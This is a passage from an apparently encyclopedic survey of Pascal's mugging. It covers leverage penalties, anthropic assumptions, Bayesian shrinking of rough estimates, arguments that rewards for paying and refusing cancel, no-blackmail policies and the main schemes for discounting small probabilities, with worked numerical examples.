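This probability is far below the one Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger, but 226 bits of evidence can overcome it, because 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸. Looking around a room provides enough evidence. If we take the world at face value, only the early inhabitants of Earth have experiences like ours, so these experiences pick out about 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries.

Doubts about the face value weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. If 10²⁰ simulated people have your present experience for every real one, your expected influence falls by a factor of 10²⁰, but the future at stake is still worth 10⁶⁰ centuries. Believing that you are unusual among human beings doesn't take much more evidence either. Someone who thinks they are one of 10,000 people who make a large contribution to preventing human extinction needs only about 23 more bits of evidence. Anyone who finds that claim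 too grand to consider should, by the same reasoning, have been far more doubtful that they live on Earth.

Yudkowsky draws from this the general rule that your experiences must be at least as rare as your leverage. An early inhabitant of Earth can satisfy this rule, but someone who claims control over 3↑↑↑3 lives cannot, because a universe with that many people would contain a great many who were hallucinating the same alley, mugger and hole in the sky.

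This improves on an agent that ignores the sky, but Yudkowsky himself found the reasoning "overly clever". He was uneasy about an agent that pays even though it puts its chance of doing any good at about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3.

In December 2017, a critic on the forum LessWrong discussed this unease in a post whose sequel is *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. The critic argued that an agent who values every life equally should gladly pay for a 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people. Anyone who is reluctant to pay, in the critic's view, shows that their utility is bounded and doesn't need a leverage penalty.

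The critic also proposed a test that separates belief from action. After opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he was telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some other surprising statement is also true. Later, a third party offers the agent a bet on that statement for ordinary money. Most people would treat the mugger's remark as a tip and accept odds they would have refused the day before. The agent with the leverage penalty must ignore the tip completely, because it depends on a story the agent still considers almost infinitely improbable. Multiplying by N corrects the agent's decision about the five dollars, but not its decisions with ordinary stakes.

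### Revising the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky would rather react to the open sky by concluding that his prior was wrong, because he thinks a good prior should almost never lead to such a surprise. He would hand over the five dollars and listen carefully to anything the mugger said about estimating probabilities. If you give a definite claim odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ and then see evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, the textbook update gives it odds of one in 10⁹⁰. He thinks you should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, and whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was ever a sensible probability.

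The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue replies that if the agent would take him seriously after seeing the sky open, and no human evidence has a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power 10²⁶, then the agent must already give him a probability of at least 1 in 10 to the power 10²⁶. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that probability is enough to favour paying before the sky opens. Yudkowsky still refuses to pay. He admits that this is not logically coherent, but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. He compares it to the case of someone who gives a theorem a 50 per cent chance of following from their axioms, then raises the figure to 91 per cent after seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious. They have learned something about what their own beliefs imply, and we do not think them irrational.

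The comparison breaks down at the point where Yudkowsky needs it most. Merely thinking of the lemma is enough to change the mathematician's estimate, but he insists that the mugger must actually produce the evidence and cannot just ask him to imagine it. The critic of 2017 supplied some numbers. Suppose the agent thinks about the open sky, decides that it would then give the mugger one chance in 1,000, and puts the chance of ever seeing such a thing at 10⁻¹². Its present probability for the mugger's story must be at least

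10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵

and no limit on its computing power prevents it from working this out. With a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives wins easily.

An agent that really held a prior of 1/N would have to give itself at most a 10¹⁵/N chance of *ever* being justified in raising it to 10⁻¹⁵. For N = 3↑↑↑3, the agent would have to be virtually certain that it will never be justified in doing so. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that some hypotheses must have tiny priors, or the total would exceed 1. But complexity priors already add up to at most 1 without a leverage penalty, and no human will ever consider nearly enough separate hypotheses to force one of them down to 1/3↑↑↑3.

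Being ready to revise a prior is good advice for people, who often discover that they estimated a probability badly. It is incomplete as a rule for an ideal agent because it does not specify how much evidence should trigger a revision or what the new prior should be. Yudkowsky called this part "formally a tad underspecified", and later edited his description of the whole problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open". Filling in the details would not help much, because the mugger could then work out what the agent would believe after each display, and the calculation above would apply again.

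### Offers that do not count people

Hanson's argument limits how many people can control N others, so a mugger may be able to escape it by offering something else. Bostrom's mugger already does this by promising Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days of life, which affects only one person. One can repair the penalty by counting days instead of people. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, only a few can be days on which all the others depend, so the chance that today is one of them is roughly 1 in 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky's more abstract version of the argument, which counts points in a finite network of causes instead of people, allows for this.

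In the comments on the 2007 post, Michael Vassar proposed a variant with pigs instead of people, in which the mugger threatens to create an enormous factory farm outside our universe. If the suffering of pigs counts morally, but an agent working out its place in the world never supposes that it might have been a pig, then a larger farm raises the stakes without making the threat less probable. Another commenter later said that ethics and anthropics (reasoning about which observer one is) must use the same measure, a condition this example violates. A creature that counts as a thousandth of a person in one must count as a thousandth in the other. A weaker condition could just limit the mismatch. If a farm of N pigs is never more than a thousand times as probable as a threat to N people, switching to pigs gains the mugger at most a factor of a thousand.

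Another commenter imagined a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and suggested that the agent should then expect to be a figment of that mind's imagination. But the mugger can specify that the giant mind does not imagine anybody. He can also promise one moment of extraordinarily intense bliss, which involves neither many people nor many days.

An agent could deal with all these offers by penalising utility itself, giving every payoff of U units a prior proportional to 1/U. The sum would still converge if a complexity penalty also applied, but the counting argument would no longer justify the prior. This approach would be a version of the dogmatic solution, which *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger.

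The mugger can also keep the people in his story but promise to label each victim, so that they know they are victims. The agent sees no such label, so if the story is true, it must be the person in control. This seems to cancel the whole penalty, although the promise adds only a few bits to the story. But the missing label is also evidence against the story. A randomly chosen inhabitant of the mugger's universe would have only about one chance in N of lacking a label, whereas everyone in an ordinary universe lacks one. The factor of N therefore returns, provided that the agent may reason as if it were a random inhabitant. Yudkowsky made this reply tentatively, and worried that it would bring back arguments like Carter's.

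### Which observer are you?

That proviso matters a great deal. Under a rule called the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who actually exist. A universe of N people with a prior of 2⁻ᴷ then gives you a chance of 2⁻ᴷ/N of being the one in control, and the leverage penalty follows. The rival self-indication assumption also treats a universe as more probable the more people it contains who might be you. If all N of them might be, the universe's prior grows by a factor of N, and the expected number of lives you could save is proportional to

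2⁻ᴷ × N × (1/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ × N

The large number returns, and the labels do not change this, because the one unlabelled person in the mugger's universe counts as much as one person in any other universe.

*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* argues that anyone who values each person equally has reason to use the second rule, self-indication. If the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it must bet on which, a bet on two produces two winners if it is right and one loser if it is wrong. To maximise expected total winnings, each person should therefore be willing to risk up to $2 to win $1, which are the odds that self-indication recommends. An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of lives most needs a leverage penalty, but this argument gives that agent some reason to adopt the rule that cancels it.

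The critic's first post had already made a similar argument about policies. In its example, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A being with power over the simulation, disguised as an ordinary man, approaches one copy and kills the rest if that copy keeps its five dollars. The other copies never experience anything like this encounter. The example specifies which copy has control, so it does not rely on a coincidence, and a policy of paying would save almost all the copies.

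A reply published two days later defended the usual verdicts without any penalty. Its author would refuse the bare mugger but pay once the sky opened, because an agent chooses a general policy and not a single payment. If people pay on a stranger's word, strangers will invent larger numbers, whereas someone who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars. This describes sensible behaviour very well, but a commenter objected that encouraging liars does only ordinary harm, which a googolplex of lives outweighs unless their probability is already minute. The author answered that people on the other worlds would be making the same decision, so the harm from a bad policy would multiply too. Both sides of the comparison are then enormous, and it is hard to see how this answer shows which is greater.

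The sequel to the critic's post reaches much the same impasse, and withdraws the suggestion that someone who values every life equally should pay. Readers had pointed out that the story about copies has a far more probable rival, in which the same number of copies exist and the only people who approach them are ordinary liars. But one can always add a larger universe:

| Copies of you | Who approaches them | Better policy |
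|---|---|---|
| N | One truthful mugger, with power over the rest | Pay |
| N | Ordinary liars | Refuse |
| N² | N truthful muggers, each with power over N copies | Pay |
| N² | Ordinary liars | Refuse |
| N³ | N² truthful muggers, each with power over N copies | Pay |

Each row outweighs the ones above it, so neither policy comes out ahead overall, just as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … converges to neither 1 nor 0. The leverage penalty gives no reason to expect a finite population, and if the population is infinite, the expected utilities diverge again.

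Yudkowsky's combined prior avoids this by giving each universe a fixed total weight. He pictures a multiverse in which each universe has an amount of reality equal to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its program, divided among everything inside it. He calls this "magical reality fluid" to mark how little he understands it. Adding people to a universe makes everyone in it less real, so self-sampling gives the right probabilities and the sum converges.

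If utility also weights each life by its share of reality, there is a strict limit on how much the mugger can claim to affect. Suppose the agent thinks its own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total. The most anyone could control is all of reality, which matters 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as the agent does. A mugger who claims more than that must also persuade the agent that its own share is smaller than it thought. If the agent assigns this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it keeps its money.

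*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* finds this the most promising form of the idea but doubts that any such quantity exists. Without one, the agent has no obvious reason to care less about a person just because their universe is crowded. And if the total amount of reality is finite, and no experience has unlimited value per unit of reality, the agent's utility is bounded after all.

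## Treating the mugger's claim as weak evidence

Complexity and leverage penalties give the mugger's story a low probability because of its content. A simpler objection is that the agent's only evidence for the story is the word of a man who wants money. Several writers start from this objection. They keep the agent's utilities and decision rule as they are, and ask how much the mugger's claim should change the agent's estimate of what paying would achieve.

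### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In one example, he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with another that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the safer bet. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site average of 3.66 stars. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

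Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way. Experience gives the agent a prior for the value of its actions, which he takes to be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Someone then estimates the value of one action at X, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation d. The agent's best guess is the average of the two figures, zero and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

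adjusted value = (0/s² + X/d²) / (1/s² + 1/d²) = X × s² / (s² + d²)

An accurate estimate survives almost unchanged, while a rough one shrinks towards zero.

The mugger's claim is very rough. Karnofsky supposes that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error grows with the claim. If d = kX, then

adjusted value = X × s² / (s² + k²X²)

This reaches its maximum of s/(2k) when X = s/k, and for large claims it falls roughly in proportion to 1/X. With s and k both equal to 1, the values are:

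| Claimed value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Suppose the good that five dollars does has a standard deviation of a thousandth of a life. Under Karnofsky's formula, no promise is then worth more than half a thousandth of a life, and a promise to save 1,000 lives is worth a billionth of a life. Each zero the mugger adds to that promise lowers its value further. The formula makes a far larger correction than cautious people usually do. Someone who thinks a promise to save X lives is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless still values it at 0.0001X lives, which grows with X.

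Better evidence can reduce the correction. If n independent estimates agree on X, each with an error of kX, the error of their average is kX/√n. With s and k equal to 1, a hundred such estimates raise the adjusted value of a claim of 10 from 0.099 to 5. For a claim of a million, it would take a trillion estimates to raise the adjusted value to half the amount claimed.

### What the bell curve assumes

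Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, answers Karnofsky on behalf of charities that try to prevent human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the essay, but anyone can check its mathematics. With k = 1, the mugger's claim favours a true value of X over a true value of zero by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.65, however large X is. The rest of the result comes from the normal prior, which makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value at the mean. The agent refuses because it was almost certain from the start that no action could do so much good.

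A prior with heavier tails can undo the result. Suppose that large effects are as likely to be bad as good, and that the probability of an effect bigger than x units, in either direction, is 1/xᵃ for any x above 1. Keeping Karnofsky's assumption about the error, with k = 1, gives approximately these adjusted values:

| Prior | Claim of 10,000 | Claim of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, s = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
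| a = 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.00035 |
| a = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a = 0.5 | 67 | 6,700 |

If a is below 1, the mugger again gains by naming a larger number. Karnofsky, as quoted by Kaas, agrees that the crucial question is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and he expects any prior that fails this test to have strange implications. But this only gives the agent a motive to want a prior that passes. Solomonoff's prior fails, because a short program can define 3↑↑↑3. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore protects the agent only if something else, such as the leverage penalty, has already justified a prior that falls fast enough.

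Karnofsky appeals to experience, including the number of projects that looked enormously valuable on paper but achieved little. This experience is good evidence about ordinary projects but provides little information about the far tail. A normal prior also fits the known record badly. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal distribution puts only one charity in tens of thousands more than four standard deviations above the median. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed with shrinking rough estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for the mugger.

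The result also depends on the assumption about the error. If the error stayed equal to s however much the mugger promised, the adjusted value would be X/2, which grows without limit as X grows. If the prior and the error were both normal on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread, a claim of X would shrink to roughly √X, so a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives would still count as about 10⁵⁰.

Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. Karnofsky's formula corrects raw estimates, which ignore how rare such large effects are. But Bostrom's Pascal starts from his considered probability, 1 in 10 quadrillion, so his expected 100 happy days already allow for his scepticism. He has no reason to shrink that figure again unless he distrusts his own judgement.

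If Pascal does distrust his own probability estimate, correcting it can have perverse results. Russell imagines two equally common kinds of mugger, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can only guess which kind he has met, so whatever he guesses, the real chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for a wallet worth one day and promises enough days to make the expected return 1.5 days by Pascal's estimate. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 days. Pascal therefore does best by paying only the muggers who seem less honest.

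A commenter on Kaas's essay suggested a more defensible version of Karnofsky's prior, which would describe the expected good an action does, including all its indirect effects. Saving one child, for example, may also slightly influence the distant future. An agent can then doubt that paying the mugger is vastly better than the alternatives without denying that vast effects are possible.

### Rewards for refusing

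Hiller and Hasan take the alternatives more seriously still. Near the end of their dialogue a Mysterious Stranger steps out of the shadows and points to the mugger's companions. Suppose Pascal declines the offer, and one of them gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own story is no less so, and Pascal cannot rule out either. The argument follows the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. If p is the probability of a reward of X days after paying, and q is its probability after refusing, then paying is worth

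(p − q) × X − 1

days. If p = q, the rewards cancel and Pascal simply loses his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan do not let the agent ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. When someone points out a new possibility, the agent may set it aside only if another possibility it had overlooked, equally probable and valuable, favors the other option. If there is a series of new possibilities, each needs its own counterpart. On this account, the mugger tricks the agent by pointing out the remote rewards for paying but not the remote rewards for refusing.

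Many small risks have no equally likely opposite to cancel them. When Pascal drives his car, the emissions might make the world slightly worse or slightly better, but worse is more likely, so the risk still counts. The mugger tries to exploit Pascal's reasoning by dividing the danger that he will knock Pascal out into quadrillionths of a second, each with a negligible chance of containing the blow. But stepping back lowers the chance for every moment, so the possibilities for and against it don't cancel, and Pascal steps back. For the same reason, cancellation doesn't remove the reason for wearing seat belts or buying insurance.

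### How exact the balance must be

However, p and q must be extremely close. If p is again 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger makes Bostrom's promise of 10¹⁸ days, refusing is better only if q is more than 99 per cent of p. For a promise of 10³⁰ days, q can be less than p by at most one part in 10¹⁴. For 3↑↑↑3 days, p and q must agree to about as many decimal places as 3↑↑↑3 has digits.

Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that only a mathematical principle could make the probability that paying the mugger saves 3↑↑↑3 people close enough to the probability that it kills them for the two to cancel. Suppose the two probabilities are exactly equal before the mugger speaks, and he then says that he will save the people. They stay equal only if he was exactly as likely to say this when planning to kill them as when planning to save them. Otherwise the slight difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, outweighs everything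 else the agent cares about.

A reader of Yudkowsky's original post defended cancellation by comparing the mugger's threat to typing QWERTYUIOP. Typing those letters might cause immense suffering outside our universe, yet nobody avoids them, because nothing suggests that typing them does harm instead of good. Another reader answered that the mugger has told us what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The comparison fails because, although complete ignorance can justify giving two possibilities exactly the same probability, even poor testimony makes one more probable than the other.

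Hiller and Hasan reply that, by Bayes's theorem, the offer should *lower* the probability that the mugger has the powers he claims. A being who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so an ordinary crook is more likely to make this offer. If we take Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ as his probability before the offer, and suppose a crook is 1,000 times as likely to make it, the probability falls to 10⁻¹⁹ and the promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth only a tenth of a day.

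This is a sound point about muggers, but it does not restore the balance between paying and refusing. The mugger can raise his promise to 10²¹ days, which makes his offer worth 100 days again unless the larger number is evidence against him. And if his testimony makes the reward less likely after paying than after refusing, Pascal has an enormous stake in refusing and would give up almost anything to make sure he kept his wallet. The Stranger concedes that Pascal should perhaps accept the offer if the totals on the two sides differ.

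### Larger promises and lying

Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply to Bostrom, describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins. Few people would play if they had to go first, as Pascal does. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a forum post, reports Baumann's view that Pascal's probability should fall as the promise grows, but objects that Pascal is estimating the chance that the man has magic, and the same magic could supply any number of days.

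A commenter replied that the content of the promise still matters. If the mugger promised an easy card trick, he might have a 0.8 chance of performing it, whatever probability Pascal had assigned to his keeping *any* promise. The author answered that the relevant event is performing the trick *by magic*, which remains extremely improbable. The commenter is right that Pascal should update when he hears the promise, but the example does not show that the update must be large enough to offset it.

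Incentives give a better reason for suspicion. A liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that even a being who could destroy vast populations might as well exaggerate and ask for $10 instead of $5. Once the number exceeds anything the victim can check, the victim learns nothing from it. This justifies treating huge promises as a sign of dishonesty. But to offset a promise of N lives, the probability of honesty must fall in proportion to N, and incentives do not obviously reduce it by that much. They might make liars a million or a trillion times as common as honest wizards without making them 3↑↑↑3 times as common.

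### A policy of never paying threats

An agent can use incentives more directly by choosing a policy in advance. Suppose it costs the mugger c dollars' worth of effort to threaten someone, and a victim hands over five dollars with probability r. The threat is profitable only if 5r exceeds c. If everyone knows that the agent never pays, r is zero for that agent, and a mugger who wants money will leave it alone. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* concludes that Yudkowsky's version disappears for an agent that commits to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides.

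The policy works because the mugger responds to it, but Kaas observes that the story can be changed so that he does not. He might carry out threats for their own sake, or be running an experiment and not care who pays. If the agent gives that possibility even a minute probability, it must again include the 3↑↑↑↑3 lives in its calculation. It can still keep to its policy, but it must then justify doing so when, by its own calculation, making an exception has higher expected utility.

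The mugger in Bostrom's version offers a trade rather than a threat. Both sides gain if he is honest, so a rule against giving in to blackmail gives Pascal no reason to refuse. A broader policy of turning away everyone who makes fantastic promises would discourage liars but also turn away the honest mugger. On Pascal's figures, the forgone reward is worth 100 times as much as all the wallets saved.

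A commenter on the 2010 post proposed a "Reformed Mugger", who offers any amount of utility the agent names and asks for nothing in return. He would gain no payment by lying, and the agent has nothing to withhold. If the probability that he delivers falls more slowly than the requested amount rises, the agent can always raise its expected utility by asking for more, so it has no best request.

### Muggings without a mugger

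Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) bases the mugger's appeal on the long-term future instead of magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that a secret organisation is about to release a plague. He says the brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Buying him a pint would supply the money.

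This Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the rest of the story one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and a population of a billion living for a century each would add up to 10¹⁶ lives. Buying the pint therefore saves

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10

lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out early anyway. The mugger accepts this and divides the value of the pint by a hundred. That leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, which is still excellent value for £2.

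The stranger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life when he considers the future of humanity, because every action has some chance of contributing to human extinction. For example, if Pascal drives to the shop near an important diplomatic building, he might collide with an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Nobody is making him an offer in this case, so nobody has a reason to lie to him, and his policy towards threats has no effect.

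Pascal argues that the possible effects of his choice cancel out. The shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, while the other uses an aggressive orange. If his business helps the blue shop survive, a future leader who shops there might be less likely to make a rash decision. The mugger answers that the frightening stories about the two shops need not be equally probable. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even a difference of one in 10²⁰ in the probability of extinction is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, or about two days, which far outweighs a slightly shorter drive.

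Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of these risks are balanced by equal and opposite ones. They are probably right about the packaging, since Pascal has no real information about which colour is safer. If his probabilities are exactly equal, the risks give him no reason to prefer either colour. But this answer holds only until he learns something relevant, and with so much at stake he has a strong reason to keep looking for such information.

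*Pascal's Muggle* suggests a more practical reply for stakes of this size. People who live early in a long history should expect to find much likelier ways to influence it, such as reducing extinction risk, and these will outweigh the effects of choosing one shop over another. Pascal can then ignore the envoys, but he may have to work on preventing extinction instead.

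## Ignoring small probabilities: what counts as small

An agent can also refuse the mugger without bounding its utilities or changing its probabilities, by treating any probability below some threshold as zero when it chooses. Bostrom's Pascal would still give the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, but would ignore that chance. He could learn from new evidence, so if the sky opened and the odds rose to one in a thousand, he would take the promise at its full value. Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, although "discounting" elsewhere usually means giving something less weight, not ignoring it.

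### Three centuries of thresholds

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1714 to answer his own St Petersburg problem. In a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, he wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they offer a very great expectation.

He did not say how small a probability must be to count as very small. According to Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon later chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 will die within a day. He argued that reasonable people ignore that risk, so they may ignore anything less likely. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die within a day, because nobody worries about that difference.

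Two philosophers have revived the idea. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but need not. One of his reasons is that ignoring them gives the Pasadena game a single expected value. He also allows that the rule might not apply to prospects with finitely many outcomes, in which case it would not help Bostrom's Pascal. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that an agent *ought* to ignore very small probabilities. His main motive was to avoid fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite good. (Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness.) Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. He thinks each person may set the threshold differently, within reason. Kosonen finds this plausible for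 private preferences but less so for ethics, where the question is which prospect is really better.

Any of these thresholds gives the St Petersburg gamble a modest price, about 13 units with Buffon's and about 50 with Monton's.

The older thresholds are much too high for ordinary life. If a seat belt saves the driver's life on one trip in ten million, an agent with Buffon's threshold has no reason to buckle up for any single trip. Monton's threshold is low enough that an agent would still count the risks in the seat belt and aircraft engine cases. It also excludes Bostrom's mugger, but only narrowly. If Pascal had answered 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in 10 quadrillion, he would have had to pay. The probability for Balfour's stranger in the pub, 10⁻¹⁵, is also above Monton's threshold. It falls below the threshold only when Pascal allows for humanity's probable early extinction, which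 lowers the figure to 10⁻¹⁷.

### A lottery with nothing left to count

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and you hold a ticket in a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, worth 1 unit, 2 units and so on up to a million. You are certain to win something, and the average prize is about 500,000 units. But each prize has a probability of one in a million, so an agent that ignores improbable outcomes would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas say it is not clear what that would mean. Lowering the threshold does not always help. If you will gain a random amount of extra life between zero and one year, every exact amount has a probability of zero.

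The same problem affects ordinary prospects. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an even chance of ten years of happy life. If the ten years count as one outcome, the offer is excellent. But they could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and an agent that lists these separately will ignore them all and give the offer no value. The value of a prospect should not depend on how finely we describe its outcomes.

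Kosonen's remedy is to treat outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to another. This removes irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the curtains during the ten years, but it does not help with the lottery, whose prizes all differ in value. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, mentions a more flexible rule, which ignores an outcome only if it is at least n times less probable than the most likely one. All the lottery's prizes then count, because they are equally likely. But suppose n is 1,000 and the ten happy years could go in 10,000 equally likely ways, each slightly better than the last. Each way has a probability of 1 in 20,000, while the chance of getting nothing is 1 in 2, so the agent ignores all 10,000 and the offer is again worthless.

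### Ignoring outcomes

Kosonen works through the possible versions of the rule, starting with the simplest, which she calls naive discounting. The agent assumes that none of the improbable outcomes will occur, scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility.

Naive discounting avoids Pascal's mugging, but it also makes the agent indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars. This indifference violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Monton responds by adding dominance as a separate rule. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this does not help in similar cases where one prospect *almost* dominates another. The rule would no longer apply if the ticket cost a cent in one state as improbable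 as winning.

Lexical discounting is a more systematic repair. The agent first compares prospects as before, and if they tie, it compares their full expected utilities. It now takes the free ticket, but it can still choose a dominated option. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, utility equals dollars, and a machine draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
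| X | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Y | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Y is the same as X except that it pays $90 more if the number is 50. The $100 prize has a probability of 0.01 under X and 0.02 under Y, so the agent ignores it in both. Under X, 99 numbers remain and 50 of them pay $10, so X is worth 50/99 × $10, or about $5.05. Under Y, 98 remain and 49 pay $10, so Y is worth exactly $5. The agent chooses X because raising the payoff on number 50 to $100 removes that number from the calculation.

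### Ignoring states

In that example the agent ignores number 50 under one option but not the other. State discounting prevents this by having the agent ignore improbable *states*, such as the drawing of a particular number, when it compares the two options. Numbers 50 and 51 now drop out of both calculations, X and Y tie at $5, and Y wins the tie-break.

States raise the same problem of description as outcomes, since any state becomes improbable if one describes it in enough detail. Kosonen's solution is again to group them by utility, so that numbers form a single state if they make no difference to what either option pays. But the grouping then depends on which options the agent is comparing. Let the threshold be 0.02, and take three options:

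| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- A beats B. Numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 0.02, which is just high enough to count, so A is worth $20 against $10.
- B beats C. Number 1 is now a state of its own, with a probability of 0.01. Without it, B pays $10 and C pays $1.
- C beats A. Numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently in each. The agent ignores both, which leaves $1 against nothing.

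If the agent always compares options in pairs, it has no best choice among the three. It could instead sort the states once for the whole menu, and B would then be best. But if someone withdraws C, which the agent was not going to choose, it switches from B to A.

Comparing every option with doing nothing would remove this dependence on the menu, but it would also bring back the mistake. In that comparison, numbers 50 and 51 form one improbable state under Y, while only number 51 does so under X, so the values are again $5.05 and $5.

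Even without a cycle, the rankings depend on irrelevant facts, such as whether the same machine decides what X and Y pay. If separate machines decide, every state in which either pays $100 is improbable, so an agent that sorts states by pair or by menu ignores all those states and ranks X above Y. It ranked Y higher when one machine decided both. Yet Y offers at least as good a chance as X of winning at least $10, and a better chance of winning $100.

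### Rounding down and trimming the tails

Stochastic discounting avoids these mistakes by using the probability of getting *at least* a certain amount. To value a prospect, the agent multiplies the smallest gain by the probability of gaining at least that much, then adds each further increase multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The agent stops when that probability falls below the threshold, and treats losses the same way. In effect, the agent rounds an improbably large prize down to the largest prize that it has a reasonable chance of equalling or beating.

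Under both X and Y, the chance of at least $10 is 0.51, and the chance of the next $90 is below the threshold of 0.03. Both are therefore worth $5.10, and the tie-break selects Y. The result is the same whether one machine or two determine the payoffs.

The choice of starting point for the layers can change which option you take. Suppose the threshold is 0.02, and you can have either $1 for certain or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of winning $10. If you measure gains and losses from your current wealth, you ignore the possible loss, and the gamble is worth $9.90, so you take it. Now suppose you have $2,000 and measure your total wealth from zero. You are certain to end up with at least $1,000, so the gamble is worth 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,010 = $1,999.90. The safe option is worth $2,001, so you take the dollar. Measuring from zero therefore lets an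 improbable loss determine your choice, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas consider somewhat more defensible than the common rule of ignoring improbable outcomes, needs no starting point. The agent lists a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, trims a fixed amount of probability from each end, and calculates the expected value of what is left. It uses the trimmed tails only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a small prospect might look like this:

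| Payoff | Probability | Probability left after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| −5,000 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0 | 30.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0 |

The bottom 1 per cent consists of the whole chance of losing 5,000 and 0.6 points of the chance of getting nothing. The top 1 per cent consists of the whole chance of the million and 0.7 points of the chance of getting 100. The remaining probabilities add up to 98 per cent, so the prospect is worth

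(0.30 × 0 + 0.49 × 10 + 0.19 × 100) / 0.98 ≈ 24.4

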